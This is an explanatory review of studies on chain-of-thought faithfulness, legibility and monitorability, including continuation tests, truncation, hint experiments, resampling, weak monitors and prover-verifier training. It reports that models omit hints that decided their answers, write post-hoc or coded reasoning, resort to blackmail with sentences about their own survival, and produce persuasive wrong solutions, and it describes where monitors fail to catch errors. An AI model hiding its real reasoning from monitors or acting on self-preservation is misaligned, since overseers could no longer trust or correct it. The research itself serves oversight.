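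A poor trace can also make a better model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with an empty reasoning block, but only 24% with traces from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model. The smaller model, by contrast, improved from 10% with an empty block to 34% with traces from QwQ-32B. Pal and colleagues conclude that no method improved accuracy for every pair of models.

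Training can raise agreement without making the shared answers more accurate. The researchers trained two small models on the medical questions with reinforcement learning, then gave their traces to the same five readers.

| Author model | Own accuracy, before / after (%) | Readers' accuracy, before / after (%) | Readers' agreement, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11 / 18 | 30 / 29 | 11 / 39 |
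| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12 / 45 | 25 / 44 | 25 / 46 |

With the first model's traces, agreement more than tripled while the readers' accuracy stayed the same. An experimenter who measured only agreement would have reported a large improvement in both cases.

In the rating study described earlier, people's ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. The traces ranked highest overall were those that Pal and colleagues assembled sentence by sentence from two models, each time using the candidate that a third model scored as least surprising. Participants rated how clear and easy to follow the reasoning was, and many lacked the medical knowledge to check it. A trace that leads models to a common answer may therefore also seem clear to people, even if the answer is wrong.

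### Using continuation to label single steps

*Math-Shepherd* used continuation to mark steps as right or wrong without human graders. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The completer model makes eight attempts from the end of each step. The paper scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, and also defines a hard label, which is 1 if at least one attempt does and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* trained its reward models on hard labels, using about 440,000 solutions.

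*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation needed by repeatedly halving the solution to find the first error. If no continuation from the midpoint succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. The method still counts a prefix as correct if any continuation succeeds. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), it then labels all steps before the first error "correct" and all later ones "incorrect", so misplacing that error mislabels every step between its actual and supposed positions.

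A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose a completer continues from the step containing 28² = 748 and corrects the slip in 25% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

so nine times out of ten, the hard label marks this wrong step as correct. Now suppose a weaker completer continues from a correct step but reaches the answer only 5% of the time. All eight attempts fail with probability

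0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

and the label marks a correct step as wrong about two-thirds of the time. Running more continuations reduces the second kind of error but makes the first kind worse. With 32 attempts, the correct step gets the wrong label only 19% of the time, but the wrong step almost always passes.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out the underlying problem that continuation estimates the chance of future success, which depends partly on the completer, while correctness is a property of the step itself. The researchers, from the team that develops Qwen, trained reward models on three kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, averaged over four sets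 of problems.

| Source of the training labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (harder) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A large model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so they can be compared fairly directly. Continuation gave better labels for easy problems and much worse ones for hard problems, as one would expect if the completer often fails to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems.

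The difference was largest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Continuation tends to miss these errors because the wrong step didn't prevent the original solution from reaching the right answer.

A test based on final answers would not reveal this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight solutions, the one trained on continuation labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%). Taking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%.

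"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" combines continuation with a judge model and keeps a solution only when both place the first error at the same step. This filter discarded about 60% of the data, yet the reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. If labels must come from continuation alone, the paper recommends marking a step as wrong only when all eight attempts to continue from it fail, because requiring more successes to count a step as correct gave worse results.

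Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, correct the labels with what is in effect a reader-only baseline. They first estimate how often the completer solves each question alone. On 3,400 solutions with human labels, completers placed the error too early mainly on questions they rarely solved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a capable completer, placed it too late mainly on questions it usually solved, probably because it repaired the first mistakes itself. For steps close to the detected error, their method replaces the hard label with

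min(c / s, 1)

where c is the completer's success rate after the step and s is its success rate alone. If the completer in the example solves the problem 60% of the time alone and 25% of the time after the slip, the label for that step falls from 1 to 0.42. If the weaker completer solves it 4% of the time alone and 5% after the correct step, that step gets the full label of 1.

The correction works only if the error lowers the completer's success rate. If the completer is strong enough to repair the error every time, it will succeed as often as it would have without the error, and the wrong step will still get a label of 1.

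## What the test can and cannot say about faithfulness

When a prefix raises a reader model's accuracy, it is tempting to reason as follows.

1. The prefix helps another model answer the question.
2. The prefix therefore carries usable information.
3. The author model therefore used that information to reach its own answer.

With controls for length, style and copied answers, the second statement follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from the second because the experiment doesn't involve the process that produced the author model's answer.

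Researchers who run the test generally accept this limit. Ballon and colleagues say they "do not address the faithfulness of reasoning traces" to a model's internal computations, and study only how inserting a trace affects the answers. Cheng and colleagues write, "We do not assume that such traces faithfully reveal a model's internal reasoning". Other researchers often do assume this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

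To support the third statement, an experimenter has to intervene on the author model itself.

### Cutting the trace and asking the author model

Lanham and colleagues introduced the truncation test in 2023 to measure faithfulness. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, then had the same model answer from what was left. They recorded how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

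The area over the curve summarises the results. It is the area between the 100% line and a plot of the share of matching answers against the share of the trace kept. Suppose a trace has four sentences, and the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as each sentence is added. The area is 0.30. It would be zero if the answer never changed.

In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there, and again checked whether its answer changed. The table gives both areas, with the model's accuracy in per cent.

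| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Area, cutting | Area, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 / 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 / 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 / 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 / 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 / 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 / 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
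| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 / 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 / 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The model already scored 82–96% on those tasks without reasoning, so reasoning had few answers left to change.

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the area had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. The correlation across all eight tasks is about 0.72, but it depends on AQuA, and without that task it is about −0.10. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, presumably because it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. How much a model depends on its reasoning is therefore not the same as how much the reasoning helps, even when the same model writes and reads the trace.

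On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning if they were larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning, but their direct measurements show only that larger models need the text less. They acknowledge that whether a model settled its answer beforehand doesn't determine whether its trace is faithful. For instance, a model might add the columns internally and then faithfully write out the same addition.

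### What an early answer means

Later studies repeated the test on reasoning models, whose traces are far longer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 and told the model to answer. Of the problems it had solved with the full trace, it still solved over 90% with the first three-quarters of the trace, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. They conclude that the essential information accumulates early and that later steps contribute little.

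The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Han and colleagues didn't report a cut at zero, so some of the problems the model still solved at the shortest cut may be ones it can solve with no reasoning at all. The model also sometimes does its working in the answer section, after its reasoning has ended. The pattern isn't universal either. In the five models that Ballon and colleagues tested on harder multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace.

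If a model's answer stops changing halfway through a trace, the model may have settled on that answer before writing anything, which would make the whole trace post-hoc (reasoning written after the conclusion was reached). It may instead have worked out the answer in the first half and spent the second half checking it, as Scalena and colleagues found in many traces.

Comparing the final answer with one given without reasoning helps to tell these cases apart. If the two differ, the first half of the trace probably affected the final answer. If they match, the trace may be post-hoc, but the answer without reasoning could also be a lucky guess, or the model may have two ways of reaching the same answer. A person who knows that 12 × 15 is 180 can still work it out on paper and rely on the written result. If they also get 180 without the paper, they didn't need it, but they may still have used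 it when they had it.

Evidence from inside the model is more direct. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five small models' final answers from their internal activations just before the reasoning began. On three of the four kinds of yes-or-no question tested, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the scores were lower, from 0.69 to 0.88.

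Cox and colleagues also tried replacing the trace with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers that had been correct. When they substituted a misleading trace on questions about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though reasoning helped least on that task. A model can evidently follow text that it didn't need, so an answer that changes after an added mistake is weak evidence that the model relied on its original reasoning.

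A further experiment pushed the models' activations towards the wrong answer while the models wrote. Some traces then included false premises that fit that answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". This shows that a conclusion can shape the reasoning written to support it, but not how often that happens without interference.

A model's reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful when the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers matched mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak.

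### Combining the two tests

Cutting the trace measures whether the author model depends on the text, and uplift measures whether a reader model can use it. The author model can depend on text that a reader model can't use, or the reverse.

| | Prefix helps a reader model | Prefix doesn't help a reader model |
|---|---|---|
| **Cutting changes the author model's answer** | Shared working: the author model finds the identity in the 1989 AIME problem by writing it out, and the reader model applies it | Reasoning only the author model can use: the trace is in a private code |
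| **Cutting leaves the author model's answer unchanged** | A sound explanation written after the fact: the author model recalls 869 and then composes the derivation | Filler: the author model restates an easy question that it can already answer |

A continuation test alone can't distinguish the two cells in the left-hand column, because the reader model receives the same derivation in both.

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to behave in several of these ways. They used puzzles that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. One version learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code. Another learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer, so any useful computation had to happen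 internally. A third received the answer in the prompt and learned to write the ordinary reasoning anyway.

They then removed each trace, paraphrased it, or replaced it with unrelated reasoning of the same length, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. The table shows the pattern they expected.

| Reasoning | Trace removed | Trace paraphrased | Trace replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
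| Ordinary | Large fall | Little change | Large fall |
| In code | Large fall | Large fall | Large fall |
| Internal, with unrelated text | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Each intervention detected the behaviour it was designed for, though the effect of paraphrasing weakened later in training on one puzzle. Lanham and colleagues had also tried paraphrasing and found that it barely reduced accuracy, which is evidence against coded reasoning in their model.

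The result for post-hoc reasoning is less informative than it looks. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's trace, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could hardly fail. A model that works out the answer internally, without being given it, would be harder to detect.

Their score also needs care. For removal it is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

where p is the probability of the original answer with the trace and q is its probability without. A fall from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.82, about the same as a fall from 90% to 35%. An experimenter who reports only this score could make a trace that almost never affects the answer look essential, so the probabilities should appear alongside it.

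The right follow-up depends on which cell the result falls in. If cutting the chain of thought changes the original model's answer and the prefix helps a reader model, the two models may still be using different parts of the text. To check this, the experimenter can alter one step and see whether both answers change accordingly. Either model may correct a single altered step, so it is better to alter several, one at a time. Even if both models follow the alterations, the results of Cox and colleagues on misleading traces are a reason for caution.

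If the author model needs a trace that doesn't help the reader model, paraphrasing and replacing the text can help distinguish whether the trace contains a code or the author model is computing the answer internally. A stronger reader model is also worth trying, because the text may be ordinary reasoning that the first reader model couldn't follow. If cutting the trace doesn't affect the author model's answer but the trace helps the reader model, probes can indicate whether the author model had the answer before the trace began. If neither test shows an effect, both models may already know the answer, and harder questions could show whether the trace matters when they don't.

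### Reasoning that omits what decided the answer

A trace can be useful to a reader model and still leave out what decided the answer. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with hints. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) placed biased examples in the prompt. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds without mentioning the examples. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to reasoning models.

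Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the effect with three small models. They first recorded a model's answer, then added a hint pointing to a different option. The hint was either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option, a piece of metadata, or a black square beside it. When a model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. Reasoning almost never mentioned the metadata or black squares. These rates are approximate, because a model classified whether each trace mentioned the hint, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time.

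Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. When they replaced some of the traces that omitted the hint with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The visible reasoning therefore affected some of the answers, even though it left out the hint.

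They also sampled many traces for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, the chance of at least one mention approached 90% for gemma-3-4b-it after 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose for the metadata and black squares hints. The 90% figure could arise even if only about 13% of individual traces mentioned the hint, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. At that rate, an overseer with only one trace to read would usually see no mention of the hint.

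In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to a continuation test on traces produced with a hint, after removing the hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace after every sentence, placed each prefix after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times. The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible.

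The prefixes therefore carried the hint's influence through ordinary-looking reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of course, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. If the hints had pointed to correct answers, the same kind of trace would presumably have produced uplift without revealing the hint.

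Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so selection may account for part of the rise, as it does for the rise in potential along correct traces. A good comparison would be traces in which the unhinted model happened to reach the same wrong answer.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes giving models clues to questions that they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it.

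This is compatible with the hint studies because the tasks differ in how much working they require. A hint such as "The professor thinks it is B" requires none, so it can influence an answer without leaving any explicit sign. A clue that takes several steps to apply is much harder to use without writing the steps down. The same distinction appears in Lanham and colleagues' results, where cutting the chain of thought had the largest effect on algebra, and in Cox and colleagues' results, where probes did worst on logical deduction.

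Uplift can support a claim about faithfulness when the author model almost never solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. If its prefix also helps a reader model that can't solve the problem alone, the simplest explanation is often that both models used the same working. The inference is much weaker on questions that are easy for the author model. Lanham and colleagues' addition problems suggest that larger models can do more without writing it down, so an experimenter has to measure accuracy without written reasoning for each new author model, as well as the reader model's own baseline.

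Hint studies can also overcount unfaithfulness. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many didn't mention the cue in those cases. It counts this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. But if the cue had no influence, omitting it from the trace leaves out nothing that produced the answer.

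### Resampling from the author model

Forced answers can miss a step that matters, such as an early plan for a calculation near the end. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the author model finish its reasoning. For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 in which the model writes something else at that point. They discard replacements that mean much the same as the original, then compare the final answers:

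importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. If a question has two possible answers and the sentence raises the chance of the correct one from 30% to 80%, the importance is about 0.58.

They applied this to 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten MATH problems. In one, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits and got 20, overlooking that the leading zero doesn't count. In the 13th sentence it turned to converting the number to decimal, and continuations from that point reached the correct answer, 19, much more often. Forcing an answer at that sentence did not reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across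 the traces, calculations scored highest when importance was measured with forced answers, while plans and changes of course scored higher with resampling.

Resampling comes closer to measuring faithfulness than uplift does, because it measures how a sentence affects the author model's own answer. It also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence of one trace would take roughly 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues note that their method doesn't fully handle answers that a model could reach by several routes.

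One such difficulty is that a model may restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some traces contained sentences that look like the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences usually disappeared for good after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A second model reading the original trace might well predict blackmail correctly because of the sentences about survival, even though they did little to cause it.

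The same paper gives a reason to distrust edits written by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, written by people, by other models or by the same model in another context. Most had effects close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An author model that ignores an inserted mistake may therefore still depend on its own reasoning. For a reader model, every prefix is text it didn't write, so its response is a poor guide to how the author model used the same words.

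A sentence can have a large causal effect without describing how the model reached its answer. In one trace from Bachmann and colleagues, the chance of success jumped at the word "corresponding". Resampling would rate that word as important, although it explains nothing about the solution.

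## What the test says about legibility and monitoring

A continuation test measures how well a weaker model can follow a trace. Legibility ratings from a strong model or a person can differ sharply from its results.

### Ratings and continuation

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, which must be in the question's language. The coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in the wrong language gets 0 for legibility but can get 4 for coverage, and a confused, mistaken trace can get 4 for legibility. The researchers scored only correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably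 needed to write out its working.

The rater detected severe damage to traces. Encoding a trace or rewriting it in a fictional language cut its legibility score to half the maximum or less, and removing the most important step lowered its coverage score. But all five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage, so the scores barely distinguish them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, although it ranked 11th of 12 in transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1, which ranked third, scored 99.2% and 98.1%.

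The two studies used different questions and assessed legibility for very different readers. The rater judges on behalf of someone with the same expertise as the person who asked, which for graduate-level science means a specialist. The rater is also a strong model, so it may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap. Emmons and colleagues intend the scores as an early warning that a model's reasoning has become unreadable. The scores are better suited to that purpose than to ranking models whose traces are all readable.

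Two invented solutions to the worked example show what each kind of measure can miss. The terse one reads, "28 × 31 = 868, and 868 × 870 + 1 has root 869." The wordy one takes two pages to multiply the four numbers out to 755,160, add 1, show that 870² is too large and 868² too small, and arrive at 869, with every multiplication checked twice. The table gives the scores one might expect.

| Measure | Terse trace | Wordy trace |
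|---|---|---|
| Strong model's rating | High, because the rater sees why the root is 869 | High, because the scoring rules don't penalise repetition |
| Person's rating | High from a mathematician, low from many others | Probably low, because it is tiring to read |
| Small model's continuation | Low until the answer appears | High from early on, because little work remains |

The strong model's rating doesn't reflect how the two traces differ for a weak reader, and the person's rating may not reflect that the wordy trace is easy to check line by line. The continuation test doesn't measure the effort of reading two pages or show whether the small model would have noticed a mistake in them.

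Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a similar conflict between what helps models and what people find clear. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using one of four kinds of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's original traces
- GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces
- GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them
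- traces from a simple program that picks out the relevant facts

Training on R1's original traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but people found these traces the hardest to understand. They rated R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 for comprehensibility and 4.65 for mental demand. They rated the program's traces, which were among the worst for training, 4.56 for comprehensibility and 2.31 for mental demand.

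For each kind of trace, 25 raters saw five examples. The paper calls the ratings medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are probably means. The traces also differed in length and in which model wrote them, so the study can't show that clarity itself made the training less effective. The experiments with swapped traces also showed that a trace that is good to train on may not be good to read. The results do show that a trace can be useful to a model without being clear to a person.

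### Traces that nobody can read

Some traces contain text that makes no sense to people, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which OpenAI's o3 wrote. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose used an AI judge to look for such text in 14 reasoning models and found it in most of them, though not in Claude models. About 29% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on GPQA questions were highly illegible. When a model had to rely on only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that it was using the illegible parts.

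The figure for R1 did not replicate. When the same code ran R1 through a different hosting service, none of the traces was highly illegible, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The original service had probably set the model up badly, and Jose has accepted that this undermines some of the paper's conclusions.

The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret because deleting any text leaves gaps. Removing the same amount of readable text would show how much of the fall came from the gaps. In another test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found almost no overall relation between a trace's legibility and whether its answer was correct.

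Before running a continuation test on strange-looking traces, an experimenter should check that the author model reaches its published accuracy on the hosting service being used. If it does, the test can detect information that a legibility rating can't. If an unrelated reader model does better with the strange text than with a shuffled version of it, the text carries information in a form that another model can use but people can't read.

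### Weak models as monitors

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether traces with high transfer utility are also easier to monitor. They gave small models a question and a complete trace, and told them to reply YES if the reasoning was fully correct and NO if they found any mistake. The monitors were the main study's two reader models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and the larger OLMo-3-7B.

The wrong traces contained either natural or injected errors. Natural errors were the author models' mistakes on questions that most of those models got wrong. For injected errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one subtle mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. Natural errors are more realistic, but injection makes it possible to use the same questions for every author model.

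Recall is the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong. The table gives the results for Phi-3-Mini. Balanced accuracy averages its recall and the share of correct traces it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The other columns give Spearman correlations with transfer utility across author models.

| Questions and errors | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Precision, adjusted for length | Recall |
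|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, injected | 0.865 | 0.900 | 0.836 | 0.618 |
| MATH, natural | 0.793 | 0.873 | 0.482 | 0.709 |
| LSAT, injected | 0.646 | 0.818 | 0.727 | −0.318 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.830 | 0.664 | 0.445 | 0.588 |
| GPQA, injected | 0.569 | 0.770 | −0.091 | −0.356 |
| GPQA, natural | 0.542 | −0.305 | −0.145 | −0.691 |

These correlations cover 11 author models because the results leave out OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second in transfer utility. With so few models, any correlation within about ±0.6 could be due to chance.

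On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was a more precise monitor of models whose traces had high transfer utility, and it caught more of their errors. The link with precision makes sense because a monitor that can't follow a correct step may flag it as a mistake. But for natural errors, adjusting for trace length reduces the correlation to 0.482, a value that could be due to chance.

The practical differences were largest for natural errors. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors on MATH but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. It caught 77% of GPT-OSS-120B's injected errors, so a test that used only injected errors would have made GPT-OSS-120B look far easier to monitor.

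On the LSAT, precision again rose with transfer utility when the errors were injected, but recall did not. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that useful traces reduce false alarms without enabling a weak monitor to find every error. With natural errors, however, both precision and recall correlated positively with transfer utility before the adjustment for length.

Phi-3-Mini can't solve these LSAT puzzles itself, and it may have caught many of the natural errors from how the traces looked. It flagged 95% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors but only 26% of the injected ones. Some natural failures may be traces that ran into the token limit, and a monitor can spot an unfinished trace without understanding the logic. The two Gemma models write short traces that should rarely reach the limit, and Phi-3-Mini caught only 7% and 14% of their natural errors.

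Precision is also an awkward measure for comparing author models, because it depends on how many correct traces the monitor sees. Phi-3-Mini flagged 40% of Qwen3-8B's injected LSAT errors, yet only 12.8% of its flags were right. For every wrong trace in the pool, it must therefore have flagged

0.400 × (1 − 0.128) / 0.128 ≈ 2.7

correct ones, so correct traces outnumbered wrong ones by at least 2.7 to 1. If that ratio varied between author models, precision would vary too, even if the monitor were equally good at judging all of them. The share of correct traces that the monitor wrongly flags would be a better measure.

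The other monitors give weaker support. Llama-3.2-1B had a balanced accuracy of 0.400 on injected MATH errors, which is worse than guessing, and it caught fewer errors in the more useful traces. OLMo-3-7B is the fairest check because its answers did not contribute to the transfer utility scores. Its precision on MATH rose with transfer utility, with correlations of 0.681 for injected errors and 0.718 for natural ones. Its correlations on the LSAT were 0.509 and 0.545, but both fell close to zero after adjustment for length.

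### Why following an argument differs from checking a fact

A monitor can often check mathematics using only the text in front of it. If a trace states that 28² = 748, the monitor can multiply 28 by 28 and find the error. If it states that one equation follows from another, the monitor can check that step because both equations are on the page. A fuller trace breaks the argument into smaller steps, and a weak model can check more of these.

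The crucial step in answering a GPQA question may be a factual claim, such as that a certain enzyme works only in acidic conditions. Nothing earlier in the trace can confirm the claim, so a monitor without that knowledge can't check it. More explanation won't help and might make a false claim more convincing. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces had the highest transfer utility on GPQA, but Phi-3-Mini caught none of the natural errors in them.

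All three monitors had balanced accuracies between 0.51 and 0.57 on GPQA, so there was little good monitoring for transfer utility to predict. A continuation test can still give high scores on such questions, because a reader model that accepts a true fact from the trace will do better even if it can't verify the fact. Accepting a false fact it couldn't verify would make it do worse. Uplift from correct traces therefore overstates how useful a weak model would be as a monitor when the reasoning depends on facts the model doesn't know.

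Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that even the strong correlations on MATH can't show that making a trace more useful would make it easier to monitor. The eleven author models differ in ability, developer, and the length and style of their traces, and any of these could affect both measures. The injections also typically made the Gemma traces on MATH about 23% longer and Kimi-K2-Thinking's 8% shorter, although the researchers meant to keep changes within 15%. Before any adjustment for length, the study reports 54 correlations between transfer utility and the monitors' precision, recall or F1 (a score that combines the two). Two or three of these would be expected to pass the usual significance test even if there were no real links.

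Having one model write a short and a long version of the same solution, as proposed earlier, could also test whether writing style affects how well monitors catch errors. Both versions would need to contain the same error at the same step. If monitors caught more errors in the long versions without raising more false alarms on correct solutions, the writing style would be responsible for the difference.

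### Training a model to be easy to check

An earlier experiment did change how a model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and worked on school-level mathematics. Each round of the game has three stages.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
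2. The prover learns two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do so.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to get the right answer. It became their most accurate prover, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

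The game, by contrast, helped the contractors judge the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and it solved substantially more problems. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

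The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers say may be flawed. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but failed with a verifier ten times smaller than that range and with one as large as the prover. The researchers can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failures, but the pattern resembles the problem of choosing a reader model that is neither too weak nor too strong.

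Later work has borrowed parts of this design. Roytburg and colleagues present their test as an extension of it to intermediate reasoning, but without the adversary. The transfer reward of Lee and colleagues also has no adversary. Leaving out the adversary makes training simpler, but the second model then isn't trained to resist persuasive mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, using second-order transfer utility to check for cheating.

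Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting the model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the checker. This could work well for an overseer who cares only about the answer, but it would not help one who wants to know how the model reached it.

### How researchers now measure monitorability

Monitorability is a narrower aim than legibility. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition taken from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025). The property may be what influenced an answer, which steps the model took, or whether the outcome was harmful, as when the model cheated on a coding task.

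To test for influence, an experimenter runs the same question with and without some factor, such as a hint. Let p₁ be the share of answers that match the hint when it is present, and p₀ the share that match without it. At least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the matching answers must then be due to the hint. If a share A of the traces behind those answers reveal its influence, the score is

min(1, A / R)

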